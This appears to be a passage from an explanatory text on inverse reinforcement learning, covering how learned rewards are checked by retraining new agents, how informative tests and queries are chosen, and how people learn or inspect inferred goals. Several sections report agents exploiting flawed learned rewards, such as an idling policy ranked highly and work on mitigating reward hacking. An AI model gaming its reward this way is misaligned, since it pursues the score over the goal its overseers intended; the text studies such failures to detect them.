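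The 5th percentile reveals the error in Beam Rider, because some of the sampled rewards give idling a very low score. It works less well in Breakout, where idling still ranks above policy A. It also gives the lowest value to the best policy in the table, which scored 401 when the best demonstration scored 32. A low 5th percentile therefore shows that the reward estimate for a policy is uncertain, which can happen with excellent play as well as with cheating.

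Brown and colleagues then added two trajectories to the Breakout ranking, placing one from the idle policy below all 12 demonstrations and one from the high-scoring policy above them. After the learner updated its belief, the idle policy's mean fell to −5.0 and the other policy's 5th percentile rose to 289.1. The two added comparisons corrected an error that the original ranking had left open, but someone had to think of idling first. All 200,000 rewards also used the same 64 features, so none of them could penalise behaviour that those features fail to register.

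A more general check is to freeze the learned reward and train new agents on it from scratch, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) did in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. This check doesn't require anyone to guess the loophole. Many methods improve the reward and an agent together, so that agent's good behaviour may depend on the order in which it learned, whereas a new agent learns only from the finished reward.

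The experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and every learner received the same number of comparisons. The only difference was how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons, with total training ranging from 1 million to 8 million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents were trained on each. Longer training made the original agents better and the new agents worse. A researcher who looked only at the original agents would have picked the least reliable rewards.

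McKinney and colleagues suggest that a skilled agent supplies comparisons mostly between good runs, so the reward gives a new agent, which starts out running badly, little guidance on how to improve. The almond-pouring robot's learned reward, which also worked poorly for training a new policy, may have had a similar gap. In a small gridworld, however, longer training did not make the new agents worse.

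Another gridworld showed the errors directly. It had two halves joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner half. The original agents rarely visited the outer half, so the learned reward there was nearly arbitrary and sometimes had false peaks higher than anything inside. Some new agents earned almost nothing. When the researchers averaged five separately trained reward models, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the models' false peaks were usually in different places. Averaging would not help if mud always lay in the shade, because all five models would learn from the same confounded data.

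*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the retraining check to rewards that its method had corrected with feedback. New agents performed nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, a pandemic and glucose monitoring. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the agents trained for much longer than the repair process had, so the paper recommends training for the same number of steps. That is useful for someone who needs a working controller, but a correctly stated goal should not need a time limit. To look for the remaining error, one can train past that point, take the behaviour that now scores highest, and check whether a demonstrator with the same option ever chooses it.

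## Choosing the next test

A learner can't rule out a wrong goal until some comparison distinguishes it from the right one. Demonstrations take time and people tire of questions, so the learner should begin with the comparison likely to rule out the most goals. An optimal robot that takes the detour in yard A and drives through the mud in yard B has a mud cost between 2 and 4 steps. Watching it cross either yard again would not narrow that range, because every cost in the range predicts the choices it already made. The learner needs a yard where some of these costs predict the direct path and others predict the detour.

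### Expected information gain

In Yard C, for example, the direct path crosses three patches of mud and the dry detour is eight steps longer. A robot with mud cost $c$ therefore takes the detour if $3c > 8$, or $c$ is above about 2.67, and takes the direct path if $c$ is lower.

Expected information gain measures how much such a test is worth. With $q$ for the test and $y$ for the demonstrator's response, it is the average drop in the learner's uncertainty about the weights:

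$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(w \mid y)\big] = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(y \mid w)\big]$$

$H$ is entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The response is not known beforehand, so the learner averages over the responses predicted under its current belief. The second form is easier to compute. It subtracts the uncertainty due to the demonstrator's noise, which carries no information about the reward, from the total uncertainty about the response.

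An optimal robot has no noise, so the gain is simply the entropy of its response. If every cost from 2 to 4 is equally likely, the robot takes the direct path with probability 1/3 and the detour with probability 2/3:

$$-\tfrac{1}{3}\log_2\tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{2}{3}\log_2\tfrac{2}{3} \approx 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

A choice between two paths yields at most 1 bit, when the belief gives each path an even chance. A robot with a mud cost of 3 would take the detour in yard C, which leaves a range of 2.67 to 4. A yard with three patches and ten extra steps would then split that range in half. Seven such halvings would leave a range about 0.01 wide.

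A noisy robot reveals less. The table keeps the same uniform belief and compares an optimal robot with a Boltzmann-rational one.

| Yard | Mud patches on direct path | Extra steps on detour | Gain, optimal robot (bits) | Gain, $\beta = 1$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Small yard | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.06 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Very large yard | 30 | 90 | 1 | 0.92 |

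If the robot is optimal, the small yard is a slightly better test than yard C. With $\beta = 1$, yard C is about five times better, because its three patches triple the effect of a given difference in the mud penalty and make the robot's choice more consistent. The very large yard is better still, but only if the robot makes fewer errors as the difference in reward between its options grows, as the Boltzmann model assumes.

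How useful a yard is also depends on which rewards the learner has not yet ruled out. Yard C would not have helped the learner choose between mud penalties of 3 and 10, because the demonstrator would take the detour under either one.

### Searching for the most informative pair

Real tasks have more features and far more possible environments, so the learner has to search for a good test. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method for cases where a person answers by choosing between two robot trajectories. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the person is Boltzmann-rational. It has two nested loops.

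The inner loop looks for the best pair of trajectories in a given environment:

1. Draw many sets of weights from the current belief.
2. Keep a smaller number that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory under each set that remains.
4. Compute the expected information gain of every pair of these trajectories, and return the best pair.

Suppose the inner loop draws mud penalties of 2.2 and 3.6 per patch. In yard B, both planned paths go through the mud, so they are identical and we would learn nothing from the person's answer. In yard C, the three patches add a penalty of 6.6 under the first goal and 10.8 under the second, so the first path goes straight and the second takes the detour.

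The outer loop looks for an environment like yard C. It proposes an environment, runs the inner loop there, and records the gain of the best pair. A statistical model of these results then predicts which environments are promising or still poorly explored, and the outer loop tries one of those next. When its budget runs out, it shows the person the best pair it has found. The environment only has to exist in simulation, so a learner can ask about a gravel road that hasn't been built.

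Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with different goals in three tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network. CRED could change the wind, the positions of the objects or the road surfaces. They scored each inferred reward by its correlation with the true reward over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for landing, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for delivery. It passed 0.95 within four questions for landing and ten for the table. A method that planned using the average of its belief, with some random exploration, levelled off at around 0.6 and had no informative questions left after about eight.

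A high correlation means that the inferred weights point in roughly the right direction, which may not be enough to predict close choices. For example, if steps and mud patches varied independently over equal ranges, $R_{10}$ would correlate at 0.975 with $R_3$, yet the two give different results for yard B.

Removing either loop made the method slower or less accurate in all three tasks. Choosing environments at random, with the same number of tries, also did worse, except in the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive. These trajectories didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered a wider range of features, although people found them harder to interpret.

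In the user study, 25 people each tried three methods, with six questions per task. The researchers told the participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so that there was a true reward to compare against.

| Method | Median correlation, table | Median correlation, delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
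| Planning under the average belief | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's differences from the other methods were all statistically significant, except the one from random trajectories in the table task. Participants also rated CRED's pairs as easier to choose between. The study shows that six well-chosen questions can recover much of a goal that people have been given, but not how well the method would discover people's own goals, which may depend on features missing from the list.

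The search takes a lot of computation because each proposed environment requires a new round of planning. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), an earlier version of the work, suggests training one policy that can adapt quickly to new weights, instead of a separate policy for every sampled reward.

### A fresh demonstration in a changed environment

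Instead of asking for a preference, the learner can change the environment and watch what the demonstrator does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) works out how much this can achieve by separating two sources of ambiguity. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant to every state's reward changes no behaviour in any environment, so experiments cannot detect these changes and do not need to. Any other ambiguity remains only until the learner tries the right environment.

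For a learner that can make any action lead anywhere, they give a procedure that removes the second kind. It begins by finding the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the states and lets the demonstrator either stay where it is or switch to the partner state, which shows which of the two is worth more. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each experiment halves the number of candidates. For each remaining state $s$, the learner then offers a choice between staying in $s$ and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. At the value of $\alpha$ where the demonstrator is indifferent,

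$$R(s) = \alpha R_{\min} + (1-\alpha) R_{\max}$$

The learner finds this value by halving the range of $\alpha$ in each experiment, for all states at once. With $d$ states and a required precision of $\epsilon$, on a scale where the worst state is worth 0 and the best 1, the number of experiments grows as

$$O\big(\log(d/\epsilon)\big)$$

For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, that comes to about 21 experiments.

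The guarantee requires an optimal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state and never changes. The learner must also see what the demonstrator would do in every state, but a single trajectory shows only the demonstrator's choices along one route. Even then, the learner has to assume that the reward is not zero or any other constant.

Few learners can redirect actions at will, but many can choose from a list of environments. For them, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule: pick the environment whose least informative result would still rule out the largest volume of the remaining rewards. If $V$ is the initial volume, then

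$$B = n \ln(V/\epsilon)$$

greedy experiments rule out at least as much, to within $\epsilon$, as the best possible strategy can guarantee with $n$. If $\epsilon$ is 1% of $V$, the greedy learner may need 4.6 times as many experiments. The proof relies on diminishing returns, since an experiment can never rule out more after other experiments than it would have done before them.

They tested an approximate version on simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which the learner could build walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random rules. The best result from a single maze had an error above 5, even though the learner saw the complete policy for that maze.

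For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, Cao and colleagues' formula shows what a second environment must contribute. The two environments have transition probabilities $T_1$ and $T_2$ and observed policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Since the reward is the same in both, every state and action must satisfy

$$\log \pi_1(a \mid s) + v_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_1}[v_1(s') \mid s,a] = \log \pi_2(a \mid s) + v_2(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T_2}[v_2(s') \mid s,a]$$

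A yard with 100 squares and four moves gives 400 equations for the 200 unknown values of $v_1$ and $v_2$. Adding the same constant to all 200 values gives another solution, which changes the reward only by a constant. If there are no other solutions, the learner has found the reward up to that constant. If the two environments are identical, the equations do not narrow down $v$ any further.

To identify the reward, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) requires at least two experts with the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or a single expert who adapts as the environment changes. The paper also proves that a milder condition is enough if the learner only needs to act well in a new environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also aims to generalise to new tasks by observing behaviour in several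 tasks.

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead of information. With $V^{\pi}_{R,T}$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $T$ under reward $R$, and $V^*_{R,T}$ for the highest possible total, they look for

$$\max_{T}\, \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

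Choosing by regret means picking the environment where even the best compromise between the remaining rewards is expected to lose the most. In yards A and B the expected loss is zero, because one path is best for every mud cost from 2 to 4. In yard C the best compromise is the detour, with an expected loss of a third of a step. Regret gives priority to uncertainty that affects performance. For example, suppose one yard has one mud patch and a detour of three extra steps, and a larger yard has three patches and a detour of nine extra steps. With an optimal robot, both yards yield 1 bit of information, but the expected loss is 0.25 steps in the smaller yard and 0.75 in the larger.

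In a simulated maze with three goals and several strips of lava, Kleine Buening and colleagues moved the obstacles between rounds. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, their method found all three goals and most of the lava. A learner that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go to the others.

Results on four simulated control tasks were less clear. The researchers gave each method 50 demonstrations, then trained new agents on the learned rewards in unseen environments. They scored those agents on a scale where 0 was random behaviour and 100 was the expert's level.

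| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopping robot | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| Running robot | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimming robot | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments was better than using one in nearly every case. Choosing them carefully helped in the maze and swimmer tasks, but random choice did slightly better in the other two. Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. For the swimmer, copying the expert's actions without inferring any goal scored 130.

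### A preference or a verdict

A demonstration can reveal a path the learner had not considered, and if there are 16 possible paths, it can provide up to 4 bits of information. A preference between two trajectories provides at most 1 bit. But a preference is a choice between two known options, whereas a demonstrator may not have noticed every option on the map. A person can also state a preference without having the skill to perform either trajectory.

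A third possibility is to show the person one trajectory and ask for a verdict on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed a method called ReQueST that generates trajectories for this purpose. It first learns a model of the environment from random behaviour. It then synthesises trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the process repeats. Each trajectory $\tau$ maximises

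$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the probability of the trajectory under the learned model and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it must be. ReQueST uses four versions of $J$ in turn, which favour disagreement between the networks, a high predicted reward, a low predicted reward, and novelty. Maximising the predicted reward shows the user what the inferred goal would most favour, so that the user can say whether it is really good.

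In one simulated task, an agent started in the lower left corner of a square, with its goal further up and to the right and a trap in the upper right. The only good states in the early reward model's training data lay in that direction, so the model predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal. The synthesised trajectories went there, the simulated user labelled those states neutral, and these labels corrected the model's error before any agent acted on it. Later trajectories revealed the trap. When the agent started near the trap, it always avoided the trap, while agents trained by methods limited to queries about states they had visited failed 75% of the time.

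All the users in these experiments were simulated, and in the task with the trap, ReQueST did better than the other methods only when the starting point changed from the agent's usual corner. In a car-racing game it did better without any such change, mostly because the other methods' trajectories were less varied and rarely went off the road. Verdicts also give little information about trade-offs. The designers set the values of the three labels themselves, for example 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe in the task with the trap, so a user who labels mud "unsafe" does not tell the learner how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid it.

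Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues (2025), in *CREStE*, used verdicts from a human operator to train a small wheeled robot that drives through cities without a detailed map. The robot first learned a reward from three hours of expert driving. Wherever its planned path diverged from the expert's, a program generated alternatives by shifting points on the expert's path, and the operator marked the unacceptable ones. The learner then looked for a reward that maximised

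$$J^E - \big(\alpha J^S + (1-\alpha) J^\pi\big)$$

where $J^E$, $J^S$ and $J^\pi$ are the totals earned by the expert, the rejected trajectories and the robot's current policy. At $\alpha = 0$ this is Abbeel and Ng's comparison between the expert and a planned policy, and at $\alpha = 1$ the learner uses only the operator's judgements.

On real streets and paths, adding the rejected trajectories reduced operator interventions by about 70%, in both familiar and new places. On a new route of nearly two kilometres, the operator intervened once, compared with 48 times for the strongest competing system. The 70% reduction is more informative for the test because the two versions of the robot were the same except for the rejected trajectories. But it is based on only two runs per location, and the operator decided when to intervene.

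### When a well-chosen test misleads

The learner computes expected information gain from its own belief, so a wrong belief can lead it to choose the wrong tests. Suppose the robot's mud cost is really 10, and it drove through the mud in yard B only because it didn't know about the detour there. The learner believes the cost is between 2 and 4. It tries yard C, and then five more yards that each split the remaining range in half. The robot takes the detour every time, and the learner concludes the cost is between 3.96 and 4. It never tries a yard that would distinguish 4 from 10, because the expected information gain from such a yard is zero under its belief.

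The run of identical answers suggests that the belief may be wrong, since its probability under that belief was only about 2%. The learner can also use a few tests to check outcomes it considers certain. In a yard where avoiding the only patch takes six extra steps, an optimal robot would take the direct path for any patch penalty from 2 to 4, so a single detour would show that the belief is wrong.

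Wrong features cause a similar problem. Suppose a robot's reward includes a penalty equal to 3.5 steps for getting its wheels dirty, but no penalty for further mud. It behaves as expected in yards A and B, then drives straight across yard C. The learner infers a penalty of 2 to 2.67 steps per patch, so it wrongly predicts that the robot will drive through a single patch when avoiding it would take three extra steps. Tung and colleagues' experiments do not test for this failure, because the true rewards were always weighted sums of the learner's features.

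Heavy optimisation can also produce questions that people cannot answer. In the car-racing game, Reddy and colleagues found that ReQueST's trajectories became incomprehensible even with a high $\lambda$, so they had to start each one from a real state and restrict how it could develop. Realistic trajectories worked best in that game, but in the task with the trap, the learner had to show the user states the agent could not reach from its usual start.

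Changing the environment may change the demonstrator's behaviour for reasons unrelated to its goal. The theorems assume that the demonstrator adapts fully to the new environment. A robot still following an old map, or a person lost in an unfamiliar maze, violates this assumption, and the learner may mistake their errors for preferences. The learner can let the demonstrator practise first and use only its later trajectories. It can also return to yard A afterwards to check whether the robot makes the same choice. A different choice would mean that the reward or the robot's beliefs had changed during the tests. The demonstrator's behaviour also reveals nothing when the task is impossible, as it was in a few of Kleine Buening and colleagues' random mazes. Choosing by regret tends to avoid such mazes, because when no policy can succeed, none does much worse than the best.

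The learner must also decide when to stop testing. CRED stops after a fixed number of questions, however much uncertainty remains. ReQueST leaves the decision to the user, who can see which behaviour the model rates highest and lowest, and whether the cases it is uncertain about are actually ambiguous. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a stricter condition, proving that if the largest expected regret over all available environments is zero, then planning with the average of the remaining rewards is optimal in each environment.

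That condition is only as reliable as the belief and the list of environments. Suppose the list contains only yards with one patch of mud and a detour of two, four or six extra steps. Once the learner has narrowed the cost to between 2 and 4, the expected regret is zero in every one, so the learner would stop. If the list also included yard C, its expected regret would be a third of a step, and the learner would keep testing.

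## Having people compare the trajectories

In CRED, people answer preference queries about their own goals. People can also compare trajectories to work out somebody else's goal. Someone who watches a robot and wonders why it ignored the shorter path is informally doing inverse reinforcement learning. Someone who inspects a learned reward has to judge whether its scores for two trajectories make sense. Both tasks depend on how well people reason from a trajectory that was not taken.

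This kind of reasoning starts early. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed infants an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Infants who had first seen the circle jump when the barrier was not in its way showed no such difference.

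Liu, Ullman and colleagues also used refusals in *Ten-Month-Old Infants Infer the Value of Goals from the Costs of Actions* (2017). Their character would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one target, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach another. Infants looked longer when the character later chose the first target over the second. The accepted and refused jumps limit how much each target can be worth, just as the robot's choices in yards A and B limit the cost of mud. The looking times suggest that infants expect efficient action, but not that they could estimate a cost with any precision.

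### Demonstrations that contradict expectations

Lee and colleagues gave 216 adults, recruited online, a harder version of the problem. Participants watched three simulated robots: the delivery robot, one that crossed two kinds of tile with different penalties, and one that could save effort by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. They knew which features mattered but had to infer the weights. Abstract shapes stood in for mud and the other objects so that participants couldn't rely on everyday knowledge. After five or seven demonstrations from each robot, participants predicted its path in six new environments.

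The experiment compared two ways of choosing demonstrations. For half the participants, a program planned under rewards a person might still believe in to predict what that person would expect, then picked a demonstration that contradicted those expectations. Yard B would do this for someone who had seen only the detour in yard A. For the other half, the program compared each demonstration with trajectories that differed from it by changing one action. By the end, both sets of demonstrations had ruled out all but the same share of possible weights, so in theory they taught the same amount.

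In each half, some participants were also introduced to the features gradually, starting with demonstrations about only two of them. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the robot's best path.

| Alternatives used to choose the demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests | Hard tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single changed actions | Gradually | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
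| Single changed actions | All together | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Paths the learner probably expects | Gradually | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Paths the learner probably expects | All together | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |

Demonstrations that contradicted expectations raised the score on the hard tests as a whole from 0.37 to 0.44 (p = 0.048) and lowered it on the easy tests as a whole from 0.90 to 0.83 (p = 0.002). The gain was only just statistically significant, and the evidence for the loss was stronger. Across all tests, these demonstrations had no significant effect on the score. Participants who saw them reported more mental effort and replayed the demonstrations more often.

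Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. Their program always looked for a highly informative demonstration, even early in the lesson, and people learn little from a surprise they cannot yet make sense of. The table supports this, because the whole loss on easy tests comes from the group introduced to all the features at once. People introduced to the features gradually did as well on easy tests as anyone else, though they reported the most effort. But introducing features gradually had no significant effect across the whole experiment, so this pattern needs to be replicated.

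Lee and colleagues rated a test as harder when fewer of the rewards a person might still believe in would produce the correct path. Hard tests would therefore rule out the most wrong rewards, but participants got 40% of them right, compared with 71% of medium tests and 86% of easy ones. Participants' confidence fell as tests got harder (correlation −0.36), so they had some sense of which predictions to doubt.

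### Checking what the learner understood

The first study chose its demonstrations in advance and never checked whether people had followed them. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, added tests during the lesson. Their program represents a person's belief by many possible weight vectors $w$, each of length 1. After a demonstration it multiplies the probability of each one by

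$$m(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \cdot w \ge 0 \\ e^{\kappa\, u \cdot w} & \text{if } u \cdot w < 0 \end{cases}$$

and rescales the results to add up to 1. The unit vector $u$ points towards the weights that fit the demonstration, and $\kappa$ sets how fast the probability falls for those that do not. The detour in yard A shows that mud costs at least two steps. With $\kappa = 5$, the belief that mud costs one step keeps 21% of its probability relative to beliefs that fit, while the belief that mud is worth as much as a step costs keeps less than 1%. The earlier program would have deleted both. By keeping them, the new one allows for a person who missed the lesson, and a wrong answer on a test can bring the mistaken belief back.

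The 206 participants were in three groups. The first saw only demonstrations. The second also took a test after each lesson and saw the correct path if they got it wrong. The third did the same, but after a wrong answer they also saw a new demonstration aimed at the mistake and took more tests until they answered correctly. The three groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests.

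Average regret on the final predictions was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and corrections, and 0.24 with the full program. Only the 43% reduction between the first and last groups was statistically significant, and it came mostly from the harder skateboard task. This fits the idea that the first study moved on too quickly, although the full program changed several things at once.

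The three groups gave similar ratings when asked whether they now understood the robot's strategy. Ratings were lower for the skateboard task than for delivery, so they reflected task difficulty, but people who had learned the goal better did not report understanding it better. A prediction test is therefore a safer way to check whether observers understand a goal than asking them.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tried showing people a trajectory the robot would not take. During the lesson, one group saw a wrong path, explained the error and drew the correct path. A second group predicted the path and explained its reasoning, and a control group only predicted. With 39 participants, the study found no significant differences between the groups, immediately or a day or so later. The two groups that wrote explanations got more answers right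 at the later test than at the first, while the control group got fewer right. Narayan sees this as a sign of better memory, but the difference was not significant and only 30 people returned for the later test.

The wrong paths came from mistakes people had made in earlier research. On some tests, most people who made a mistake had drawn the same wrong path. One common mistake was to drive through mud to reach the package, as if crossing one patch were less bad than taking two steps. The detour in yard A should rule out that belief.

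Narayan also collected 363 written explanations. Most described the costs and rewards of features, and fewer copied earlier demonstrations or just restated the task. Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 mainly reasoned about costs, and they predicted the robot better than most of the others. This supports modelling people as inverse reinforcement learners, but the other groups had only one to four members each. People who are good at such puzzles may also be more likely to explain themselves this way.

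### Pairs of trajectories for an inspector

An inspector starts with a reward function that a program has already learned, often a neural network whose weights are hard to interpret. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes showing the inspector two short trajectories that start in the same state, along with the average reward per step that the learned function gives each. In the paper's example, a car that drives straight scores +4, while one that swerves towards the other lane scores +2. The inspector can then form a hypothesis about what the function penalises.

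Most possible pairs would be uninformative, so Wehner and colleagues rate each pair on six criteria drawn from research on explanation.

| Criterion | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward, in either direction |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings on the two trajectories |
| Diversity | Pairs unlike those already shown |
| State importance | A starting point where the policy strongly prefers some actions |
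| Realisticness | A counterfactual with a high reward compared with the original |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories |

The program rescales each criterion to a value $q_i$ between 0 and 1 and adds them up with adjustable weights $\omega_i$:

$$\rho = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \omega_i\, q_i$$

To find a pair with a high $\rho$, Wehner and colleagues adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. The search treats each state on the original trajectory as a possible branching point and builds a tree of the actions that could follow:

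1. Follow the more promising branches to a point with an untried action.
2. Add that action to the tree.
3. Continue with random actions, with a 35% chance of stopping at each step.
4. Calculate $\rho$ for the resulting pair and update the estimated value of every choice that led to it.

After ten rounds the search commits to the best action and starts again from the next state. Once it has tried all the branching points, it returns the best pair. This takes about 15 seconds per pair. A simpler method, which makes three deviations from the original and then follows the policy, takes about 5 seconds but finds pairs with a lower average $\rho$.

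Together, validity and realisticness steer the search towards paths that score higher than the original under the learned reward. If a counterfactual scores $d$ points higher, both criteria favour it, but if it scores $d$ points lower, they conflict. The search could therefore reveal mismatches between the learned reward and a demonstrator's behaviour, but only if it started from the demonstrator's own trajectories. In Wehner and colleagues' experiment, the original trajectories come from a policy trained on the learned reward, so a higher-scoring counterfactual shows only that the policy failed to find a better path.

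Short excerpts can also leave out how a path ends. The search cuts the original to the length of the counterfactual, and its trajectories averaged fewer than three steps. Suppose an inspector examines $R_3$ in yard B, where the robot drove through the mud, and the counterfactual stops after four steps of the detour. The direct path averages −1.75 per step and the unfinished detour −1, so the reward seems to favour the detour. Over the whole crossing, the direct path scores −7 and the detour −8. The excerpts show the reward for individual steps accurately, but would lead the inspector to the wrong conclusion about the robot's choice.

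### A neural network in place of the inspector

Wehner and colleagues tested the pairs in a simulated burning building, a 6-by-6 grid with seven people to rescue and a fire extinguisher in one corner. The true reward was 10 for each rescue and 1 for each step using the extinguisher. An agent trained on this true reward produced 1,000 demonstrations. The learner used them to infer a reward, represented by a neural network, and the search then produced pairs to explain the inferred reward.

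The researchers used a second neural network instead of a human inspector. It received 46 measurements of each trajectory, such as the number of people rescued and the average distance to the nearest person. It learned from 800 pairs to predict the average reward of each trajectory and the difference between the two. The researchers then compared its predictions with the learned reward's actual values on 600 new pairs, 200 each from the tree search, the simpler method and random generation.

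Training on pairs from the tree search gave the best results, and random pairs gave much worse ones. But no correlation on the mixed pairs exceeded 0.60, so the predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including too few examples and information lost in the 46 measurements. The learned reward was also noisy and often gave different values to situations that looked alike.

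Wehner's thesis, *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions*, reports that the network did far better on new pairs made by the same method as its training pairs, with correlations of at least 0.95. A stand-in can therefore appear to have learned a reward almost perfectly when the test pairs resemble its training pairs. The same could happen with a human inspector, so a check on the inspector should use trajectories generated by a different method from the ones the inspector learned from.

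To find out which criteria mattered, Wehner and colleagues generated pairs with 30 random sets of weights and measured how much the network learned from each set. Validity had the strongest relationship with learning. Realisticness, proximity, diversity and state importance were moderately related to it, while sparsity had almost no relationship or a slightly negative one. Yet the most successful set of weights gave sparsity a high value of 0.85. The researchers say this may be a fluke, since they tried only 30 sets.

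The result for sparsity is the least likely to carry over to people, because a person can keep only a few measurements in mind, while a network can adjust to 46 at once. The number of examples is also unrealistic, since 800 pairs at half a minute each would take an inspector more than six and a half hours. Wehner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show that the pairs inform people, and that they studied only one learned reward in one environment.

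The network's task was also easier than an inspector's would be, because it had to predict the learned reward, whereas an inspector has to notice that the reward is wrong. Someone could learn to predict that a reward favours idling and still not realise that this is a fault, especially if the idle agent seems to have a good reason to wait.

### Whether one contrast reveals the cause

The car example shows that a single pair is hard to interpret correctly. The second car both swerved and came close to the other lane, so the scores cannot separate the effects of the two features, just as they could not separate mud from shade when the two always occurred together. An inspector who concludes that the reward penalises swerving would wrongly expect a low score when a car swerves towards the kerb to avoid a cyclist.

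A second contrast can separate the explanations. Suppose the car swerves just as sharply towards the kerb. If it scores +2, swerving accounts for the whole difference, and if it scores +4, closeness to the other lane does. If it scores +3, each accounts for half. This reasoning assumes that the two effects add, which may not be true of a neural network's reward, so the inspector would also want to see a car that drifts towards the other lane without swerving.

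People may not ask for the second contrast. Lee and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to explain events in terms of a few causes and a few alternatives. If the first cause that comes to mind fits the pair, they may have no reason to look for another. Narayan's participants explained why a trajectory was wrong, but Narayan sorted the explanations by style of reasoning and did not record whether each one named the right cause. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Wehner and colleagues measured what people conclude from a single pair, so how often they get the cause right is unknown.

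Wehner and colleagues' criteria don't ensure that a pair isolates one cause. In the research they draw on, sparsity means changing only a few features. They instead favour short trajectories, which are easier to take in but can still differ in several ways. Validity, the criterion that helped the network most, may add to the problem. It favours larger differences in reward, and candidate pairs with larger differences tended to be longer and less alike, which gives a person more possible causes to choose from.

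Changing one feature at a time, where the environment allows it, would be better for a human inspector, even if the difference in reward is smaller. The inspector can also write down a prediction for the next pair before seeing its scores. Someone who blames swerving would predict +2 for the car that swerves towards the kerb, and would immediately see from a score of +4 that they were wrong.

### Relying on an inspector's approval

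Adding more inspectors will not necessarily correct mistakes, because people often make the same ones, as the shared wrong paths in Narayan's study suggest. If inspectors made different mistakes independently, the correct answer could still get the most votes. But if 44% of inspectors judge a hard case correctly, the rate in Lee and colleagues' better group, and all the others make the same error, a majority of 25 inspectors would be right only about 27% of the time, compared with 44% for a single inspector.

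An inspector's approval is stronger evidence that a reward is correct if inspectors rarely approve wrong ones. Researchers can measure how often they do by mixing in rewards with known faults, such as showing people $R_{10}$ as well as $R_3$ in a task where 3 is the right mud cost. If inspectors approve 90% of correct rewards and 60% of faulty ones, one approval moves even odds that the reward is correct to only 1.5 to 1. If they approve 10% of faulty ones, the odds become 9 to 1. The planted faults should resemble those inspectors are likely to face, such as rewarding survival instead of success, because people who can spot a wrong mud cost may still miss a confounded feature.

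## Testing goals inferred from language models

When the demonstrator is a language model, a trajectory is the text it writes in reply to a prompt, or a series of tool calls, such as searching some files and then editing one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time), there are $10^{100}$ possible replies of only 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

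Sensible alternatives to a language model's reply are easy to get. The learner can sample more replies to the same prompt to see what else the model does and how often, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient again from the same starting condition. The learner can also give the prompt to an earlier version of the model. Those replies show what the model would probably have written without its latest training, so comparing them with the current model's replies shows what that training changed. If the replies include tool calls, the learner also has to run each alternative in a copy of the environment to see where it leads.

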